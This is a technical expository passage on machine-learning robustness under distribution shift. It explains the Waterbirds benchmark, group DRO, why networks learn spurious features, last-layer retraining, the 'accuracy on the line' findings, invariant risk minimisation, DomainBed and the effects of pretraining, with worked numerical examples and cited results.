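To study such errors in a real network, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background:

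| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy. The paper estimates in-distribution accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

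A standard image network trained by ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. Failure on a small group barely changes the average. Waterbirds on land made up 56 of 4,795 images, so a 40% error rate on them would add less than half a percentage point to the average error. The average can also hide unreliable confidence. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tested prediction sets, which list candidate labels and should include the right one at a stated rate. With a single threshold for all groups, the sets included the right label for 89% of test images but only 51% of those in the worst group.

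The otter example does not fully explain the 60%, because the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had not sacrificed accuracy on any training group. The trade-off appeared when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit with a strong L2 penalty, which increases the loss when network weights are large. ERM then correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images and 21.3% of its test images, while average test accuracy was 95.7%.

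The penalised network made its errors where training examples were rare, as the single brightness cut did with hares and badgers. A network that can fit every training example may still fail on new members of the small group, and this failure needs a separate explanation.

### Why networks use the background when the shape would do

If the shape identified the species with certainty, the optimal predictor would be right in every group, and the minority's low weight would not matter. P(y|x) would also stay the same at every site, so the earlier result about covariate shift would apply.

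Yet networks use backgrounds in such tasks too. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why and found two mechanisms in linear classifiers, which classify by the sign of a weighted sum of features.

They call one of them geometric skew. Many weightings may classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most models, approaches one of these weightings, the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest overall weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

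Suppose each photograph has a shape score that is always positive for otters and negative for martens, but close to zero when the animal is hard to make out. The background score is +1 for water and −1 for trees. Thousands of photographs have a fitting background, and the hardest of these has a shape score of magnitude 0.2. Few photographs have a misleading background, and the hardest of these happens to have a shape score of magnitude 1.

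To classify by shape alone, the model needs a shape weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. With a shape weight of 1.67 and a background weight of 0.67, the hardest fitting photograph scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 and the hardest misleading one scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The size of these weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 1.8 instead of 5. The max-margin classifier minimises this size, so it uses the background. It makes no training errors, but it will misclassify any new photograph with a misleading background and a shape score below 0.4.

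Nagarajan and colleagues proved a theorem for the general case. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. The weight on the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As r approaches 0, the lower limit approaches 1, and as r approaches 1, the upper limit approaches 0. In the example, r is 1/5 and the limits are 0.11 and 4. On images of handwritten digits, they observed that the required weights grow with the number of examples, so a small minority group has a small r. They suspect the weights grow because larger samples contain harder cases.

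Statistical skew results from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the simple correlation between each feature and the label. If the background agrees with the label with probability p, these steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95%. Later steps can remove this weight, but they shrink as the losses shrink. The background's contribution relative to the shape's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so increasing t from a thousand to a million only halves it.

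To isolate this effect in neural networks, the same paper took a dataset with equal numbers of fitting and misleading examples and duplicated the fitting ones until they outnumbered the misleading ones 10 to 1. Copies do not change which example is hardest, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature. The theorems also show that a linear model does not rely on this feature when both skews are absent, but they cover only a class of deliberately easy tasks.

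Another explanation is that networks learn simple features first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts the label by itself. A third input agrees with the label in most examples, and the network learns to use this shortcut exponentially fast. The majority examples then have small losses, so learning slows down and the correct rule remains suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

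The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how the network could recover in this way, with minority examples dominating the updates once the majority examples have little loss left, which can push a capable network towards the harder feature. The two accounts are compatible if the minority has this effect only when it is large enough.

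Sample size matters here, unlike in the otter example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, which favours the rule that needs the fewest total bits to describe it and to record the labels given the rule. Recording the exceptions to a background rule with 5% error takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. If a perfect shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes smaller after about 35,000 photographs. A shape rule with 8% error would need 0.40 bits per photograph, more than the background rule, so its total would never become smaller. In the paper's experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also identifies cases where less data is safer, because a larger sample would justify learning a complicated but unreliable cue.

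The outcome also depends on settings outside the definition of ERM, such as the learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates made networks less reliant on spurious features across a range of datasets. Their analysis suggests that this happens because such networks make confident mistakes on minority examples during training.

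The pattern extends beyond image classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematics questions with a Python interpreter. During training, the factual questions came with an irrelevant pair of tags. When a mathematics question came with the same tags, the agents called the search tool.

### Changing the weights

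If the harm comes from weighting groups by their size, importance weighting is the obvious remedy. Weighting each example in group g by 1/π_g makes every group count equally. In the otter example, the background rule then has a weighted error of 50% and the shape rule 8%, so ERM selects the shape rule.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, goes further and minimises the risk of the worst group:

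minimise over h: max { R̂₁(h), …, R̂_m(h) }

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. After drawing an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over training until their losses fall.

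The average risk on any mixture of the groups is at most the risk of the worst group. Low worst-group risk therefore protects against any shift that only changes the groups' shares, but not against a group missing from the training data, such as the reserve's night photographs.

Group DRO did not reliably help without strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the highest group loss is about as low as the average. With a strong L2 penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM.

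Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In that regularised network, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

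In their final comparison, they tuned the regularisation separately for each method. The comparison included MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never".

| Average / worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
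| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Equal weights made both figures worse on MultiNLI, apparently because the network fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, but these labels are often unavailable (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Approximate groups can be good enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, added four irrelevant attributes, and still obtained 78.9% on the original worst group. But *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that unsuitable groups can make the method useless. Suppose that in group A, all the examples with the cue and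 half of those without it have label 1. In group B, half of the examples with the cue and none of those without it have label 1. The cue is equally common in both groups. In either group, and in any mixture of the two, label 1 is 50 percentage points more common with the cue than without it, so no choice of group weights removes the correlation.

### Why weights can stop mattering

The need for regularisation fits an earlier finding about weighted training in general. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared by the end. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label. Networks that differed only in their random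 starting point agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting point. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, every step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label. Weights on the examples change the path to that solution, but not the solution itself. The paper proves a similar result for very wide neural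 networks, and shows that regularisation makes a difference only if it noticeably lowers training performance.

These theorems apply to training that continues indefinitely, so weighting may still help if training stops earlier. They explain why a weighted objective can succeed in one experiment and fail in another on the same data.

Larger models can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave the groups equal weight and varied the width of a network trained on CelebA. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks wide enough to fit all their training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

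The paper proposes that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. On Waterbirds, a model can use the background to classify 4,555 images and memorise the 240 exceptions. If the birds are harder to recognise than the backgrounds, relying on the birds may mean memorising more images. In simulations, increasing model size was harmful only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was much clearer than the genuine one. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found direct signs of memorisation, as intervening on certain neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority.

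Discarding majority examples works better than giving them less weight. Cutting every Waterbirds group down to 56 images leaves 224, less than 5% of the data. In these experiments, a large model trained on such a balanced subset did about as well as a small model trained on everything, on average and on the worst group. Geometric skew may explain this, because a down-weighted photograph still has to end up on the correct side of the decision boundary, while discarding most of the majority probably removes its hardest cases.

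### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods try to change what the network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) questioned whether that is necessary in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

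| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background fits in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background fits in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background was removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. The network trained with ERM had learned the useful features, but the background influenced its answers too much.

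The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of validation images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as good as group DRO's results. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set. Their ERM baseline of 74.9% was 11 points above the tuned baseline in the group DRO study, so any reported gain on Waterbirds depends partly on how well the baseline was tuned.

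The Waterbirds networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have been able to recognise birds. To test networks without pre-training, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer recovered nearly all the achievable accuracy. Recovery was much less successful when the digit matched the label in every image and the harder object was a car or truck. This result agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a simple feature can suppress a complex one when exceptions are extremely rare.

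Later work found that retraining the last layer on even an unbalanced held-out set could improve worst-group accuracy, suggesting that retraining itself helped. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the groups were better balanced. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first network got wrong.

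The new last layer is also trained with ERM, but on data where the background no longer predicts the label. The improvement therefore comes from information about the exceptions, which someone has to supply by labelling groups, balancing the data or making assumptions about which examples are exceptions. Invariant risk minimisation, another proposed remedy, is designed to get this information from differences between several training environments.

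### When favouring the majority is right

If next year's photographs have the same mix as this year's and every mistake is equally bad, the background rule is the right choice, because it makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 photographs while the shape rule makes 80. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models trained by ERM, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on in-distribution data.

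In the tuned comparison on Waterbirds, switching from ERM to group DRO reduced worst-group error from 36.3% to 8.6% but raised average error from 3.0% to 6.5%. Someone who expects the same mix of groups as in training, and cares only about the total number of mistakes, should therefore prefer the ERM model.

In the otter example, the background rule has the lower error as long as the background misleads in fewer than 8% of the photographs in use. Even if the mix of photographs stays the same, weighting mistakes unequally can reverse the choice. If a mistake on a photograph with a misleading background counts c times as much as any other mistake, the average loss is 0.05c for the background rule and 0.076 + 0.004c for the shape rule. The shape rule has the lower average loss once c exceeds 1.65.

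Minimising the worst group's risk can be a poor objective even when small groups matter. Suppose 30% of the labels in one group are wrong at random. No model can have a measured error below 30% in that group, so the worst group's error never falls below 30%, and reducing another group's error from 25% to 5% does not improve the objective.

Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on where the model will be used. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that recognised pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by using metal tokens specific to each hospital. Within those hospitals, the tokens helped predict the diagnosis, so using them could lower the average error. At a hospital with different tokens, a model that relies on them loses part of its evidence, and this loss does not show up in its in-distribution score.

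## Whether lower error on familiar data carries over to shifted data

When researchers compare many models, those with the lowest error on familiar data usually also have the lowest error on shifted data. This is the most serious objection to the case against ERM, because it suggests that better ordinary training also solves much of the problem of shift. The pneumonia networks, however, gained in-distribution accuracy from a cue that failed at other hospitals. If this were common, low held-out error would be a poor reason to trust a model in new conditions.

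### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks. For each pair of distributions, they trained a set of models on the first and plotted each model's accuracy on test data from the second against its accuracy on held-out data from the first.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which bends trends near the top of the scale. Each accuracy a was therefore converted to Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

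| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | A later reproduction of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later reproduction of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Unfamiliar cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
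| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | Unfamiliar cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line relating accuracy on shifted data to in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually runs below the diagonal, so models still lose accuracy under the shift, but their ranking carries over. On CIFAR-10, training models for longer, changing their settings and adding training data all moved them along the same line, so the correlation is not only between unrelated models. For shifts of this kind, lowering ID error also lowers error on the shifted data.

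### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, which predicts the sign of θ·x, the accuracies under the training distribution P and the shifted distribution Q satisfy

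Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero, leaving a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, as in one of the paper's simulations, a model with 5% ID error has 12.5% error after the shift, and one with 1% ID error has 5.2%.

The derivation requires Δ to be independent of θ. This fails if training has put a large weight on the background and the shift reverses the relation between background and species. The shift then acts along a direction the classifier relies on, and the last term can outweigh the first.

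The theory also predicts that the linear relationship weakens when the shift changes the shape of the data's covariance. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital does not rise linearly with ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at that hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

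Many predictors have about the same ID risk, so the training objective does not determine which one training produces, and the result depends on incidental choices such as the random seed. Researchers call this underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing only the seed produced a range of OOD accuracies on Camelyon17. The two predictors that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree at night are an extreme case. Choosing between such predictors requires outside information, such as labels from the new setting or knowledge of which features to ignore.

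### When a better score goes with worse performance elsewhere

In the otter example, the background rule has higher ID accuracy, but the shape rule does better at a site where backgrounds carry no information. Choosing by ID accuracy would therefore select the wrong rule for the new site.

Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, call this misspecification and looked for it in Camelyon17. They took ten trained networks that differed only in random seed and retrained only the last layer of each for ten passes through the data. In nearly every case, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, although ID accuracy changed very little. They then trained 24 copies of the layer together, with a penalty that made the copies rely on different features. Some of these had lower ID accuracy than the ERM versions but clearly higher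 OOD accuracy. In several networks, the two accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose further.

Earlier studies could miss this because they compared finished models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models from the tenth pass and pooled all ten seeds, the falling trends disappeared and the results looked like plain underspecification. Their evidence came from one dataset and retrained last layers, but the later conference version of *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports the pattern on several real datasets.

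A positive overall trend can also hide subsets of a test set where the trend reverses. Suppose a better-trained model gains eight points on three-quarters of the OOD examples and loses four on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by five points, which hides the loss. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which OOD examples each model got right, and used gradient descent to find the subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest correlation. Such a search can succeed by chance, so they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

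In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. In other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up 40% of the images from Camelyon17's fifth hospital, 25% of those from an unfamiliar camera trap and 6% of a set of sketches.

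The correlation was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so the search had not simply found the hardest ones. It had not simply found the least familiar ones either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images farthest from the training data, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, the correlation was often positive, and the strongly negative values from the search did not appear. A measure of unfamiliarity can therefore miss inputs on which a model's shortcuts do harm.

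The search selected for subsets where the relation is reversed, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a user's own data will resemble one. A hospital whose patients matched those in the full X-ray collection could still choose a good model by ID accuracy.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that under those conditions in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do have one, so they are poor tests of methods for removing spurious features. This explains why the correlation appears so often in research, but nobody has a representative sample of real shifts to show which kind is more common in use. If most real shifts resemble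 the benchmarks, ID accuracy remains a good guide to OOD accuracy for most users.

Measuring OOD accuracy directly would avoid the question, but it requires labels. Algorithms that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data fail in much the same circumstances. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on datasets whose subgroups carry strong spurious correlations, but not on datasets whose subgroups are ordinary categories without such correlations.

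### Invariant risk minimisation

If data from one source isn't enough to tell a stable feature from a spurious one, data from several sources might be. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture in 80% of the first set and 90% of the second. The association between cows and pasture is strong in both sets, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may differ again elsewhere. Shuffling the sets together loses this information, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats them as separate training environments.

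Their main example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a number Y to predict:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best linear predictor in each depends on the inputs it may use:

| Inputs | Best predictor when σ² = 10 | Best predictor when σ² = 20 |
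|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the rule 0.0625 X₁ + 0.9375 X₂. In distribution, this rule is far more accurate than predicting Y from X₁ alone, with a mean squared error of 0.94 compared with 15. But if X₂ comes from a broken sensor that always reads 100 in a new environment where σ² = 10, the error of ERM's rule is about 8,800, while that of the X₁ rule is 10.

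To find the stable rule, IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all training environments e
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them

Here R_e is the risk in environment e. In the example, a representation that keeps only X₁ meets the condition, because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. A representation that discards both inputs also meets it, but has a higher risk. One that keeps X₂ does not meet it.

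Checking the condition exactly would require a separate optimisation in every environment, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

minimise over Φ: the sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ now gives the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope in some environment is not zero, scaling all predictions up or down would lower the error there. For ERM's rule, the slope is +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM selects this rule, but their squares add up. For the X₁ rule, both slopes are zero. The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalises instability, and in this example it must exceed about 41 for the X₁ rule to have a lower objective value than ERM's.

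Group DRO would not find the X₁ rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst training risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. Every such average here favours a large coefficient on X₂.

IRM depends on training environments that differ in the right way. If σ² were 10 in both, ERM's rule would satisfy IRM's condition too. Another problem is that a large network may predict every training label exactly. Rescaling its output then cannot reduce the error, so under squared loss the penalty is zero whichever features the network uses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that highly flexible models may satisfy the penalty without generalising any better. It adds that the original guarantees mainly concern regression, and that later guarantees for classification need more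 specific assumptions.

Requiring a constant P(y|x) can also be too strict, because it may rule out useful predictors when the process that generates the label changes between environments. Goddard and Xiang (2026) study this case in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. Their method needs only part of the relation to be stable, and works out the rest from unlabelled test data. Suppose that among patients of a given age, a blood marker averages 6 in the ill and 2 in the healthy at every hospital. If it averages 3 among patients of that age at a new hospital, a quarter of them are ill, since 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. The same calculation recovered the share of deer from unlabelled photographs, but here it is repeated for each value of the other inputs. On simulated data and on measurements from a controlled optical apparatus, the method did better than both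 standard training and existing invariance methods.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, soon tested it and seven other specialised methods against well-tuned ERM. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, which runs the comparison on seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random choices of settings for every method, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

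They also varied how to choose among the 20 settings, since no labelled data from the test domain would normally be available:

| Average OOD accuracy, with settings chosen by | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy on training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Data from the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

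No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of these procedures. The ERM baseline used strong data augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than most earlier work. It beat the best published results on four datasets. Some of the gains reported earlier for specialised methods may therefore have come from weak baselines.

The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the test domain to choose settings, IRM scored 70.2% there and ERM 58.5%. When they used the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM could find the better rule, but they did not select it when they validated on familiar data. The linear example would lead us to expect this, since the stable rule has the higher ID error. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0%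 and ERM 70.7%, even with settings chosen on the test domain.

DomainBed shows that ERM was hard to beat on these datasets, but its accuracy was still only 47.2% on photographs from unfamiliar camera traps.

### Average error and worst-case error

ERM's strength in such comparisons has a theoretical basis. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers the case where environments are random draws from a single distribution. If the reserve chose its existing camera sites at random and will choose new ones in the same way, the i.i.d. assumption holds for sites instead of photographs. Then, as the number of sites grows, no method can achieve lower average error over new sites than ERM without further assumptions.

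The number of sites is now the effective sample size. A million photographs from each of ten sites would still be a sample of ten, just as a burst of near-identical frames gave little more information than one photograph.

The justification also covers only the average over sites, not the worst site or one chosen in a different way. Arjovsky gives a version of the linear example in which X₂ equals βY plus noise, with β at 10 and 20 in the training environments and at −200 in a possible new one. A rule that infers Y mainly from X₂ would predict the wrong sign in the new environment. Knowing that β varies is a reason to discard X₂, but ERM does not use this knowledge. Someone without such knowledge who expects new sites to be like the old ones has little reason to replace ERM.

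### IRM under reversed shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text classification, with shifts designed to make shortcuts fail. In one set-up, they inserted a word that agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, then completely reversed the association in the test data. Other set-ups created the shortcut through a hidden common cause or biased selection. They used three datasets and trained only a linear classifier on a frozen, pre-trained language model.

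In all nine combinations, IRM was more accurate than ERM on the shifted data, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and less accurate on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. For film plots with an inserted word, ERM's accuracy was 81.2% on familiar data and 14.7% after the reversal, while IRM's was 79.0% and 72.8%. A developer who compared only accuracy on familiar data would have chosen the method that did worse on shifted data every time. IRM's advantage tended to shrink as the training environments became more similar, and when they are identical, there is no instability for IRM to detect.

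Shortcuts can also occur in real data, such as the association between gender and profession in a collection of online biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled biographies from ten pairs of professions so that gender matched the typical pattern in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern. On the reversed data, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM.

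A less extreme test, with actors' names inserted into 5% of film reviews, showed that enforcing invariance too strongly can lower accuracy. A moderate penalty raised accuracy on a mixed test set from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times stronger made the model much less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

These results are consistent with DomainBed's. Here the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments that exposed it, and the small linear classifier avoided the problem of fitting every training example perfectly. Full reversal is also about the worst shift for a model that relies on a shortcut. IRM can work when its assumptions hold, but there is still little evidence that naturally occurring environments often satisfy them.

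### Broad pretraining

Many current systems start from a network pre-trained on a very large and varied dataset, often gathered from the web. One explanation for the benefit is that fewer inputs are then out-of-distribution. If the dataset includes night photographs, images from a reserve's night cameras are no longer entirely unlike the training data.

Coverage alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose night photographs make up 0.1% of the training data and 30% of the photographs in use. Each night photograph then has a weight Q(x)/P(x) of 300. The earlier bound for covariate shift becomes finite, but the excess error can still grow up to 300-fold, so an average excess of 0.1 percentage points in training could become 30 points in use. Even this bound applies only loosely, because pretraining usually involves a different task from the final one.

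In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained further on the task's own data (fine-tuned) generally did better on both familiar (ID) and shifted (OOD) data than networks trained from scratch. On the CIFAR-10 reproduction and the satellite images, both groups fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, so pretraining improved OOD accuracy about as much as its effect on ID accuracy would predict. On camera traps, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help a network cope with new camera positions, while satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. On Camelyon17, pretraining did not make OOD accuracy any easier to predict from ID accuracy.

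They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on its images. These networks lost accuracy on the reproduced test set, but less than the usual linear trend would predict. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the original data too closely, and part from the new images being harder.

A pretrained model may also score well on a shifted benchmark because its training data already contained the benchmark's styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that this may be true of web-scale collections, and builds large training sets without those styles so that researchers can test for it. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that recent gains may come from stronger pretraining instead of better methods for handling shift.

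Pretraining does not remove a spurious correlation from the data used afterwards. In tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, a linear classifier trained by ERM on top of a pretrained language model classified only 8.4% of attorneys' and paralegals' biographies correctly when the link between gender and profession reversed. The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained, on ImageNet, and still relied on backgrounds.

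The reversed relation, in which better ID accuracy went with worse OOD accuracy, disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues used models pre-trained on images and text without any task-specific training. On the subsets that had shown it, the weakest correlations across datasets now ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because these models' training data may have included both the "familiar" and the "shifted" examples, or neither.

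## Selective prediction and why its confidence threshold fails under shift

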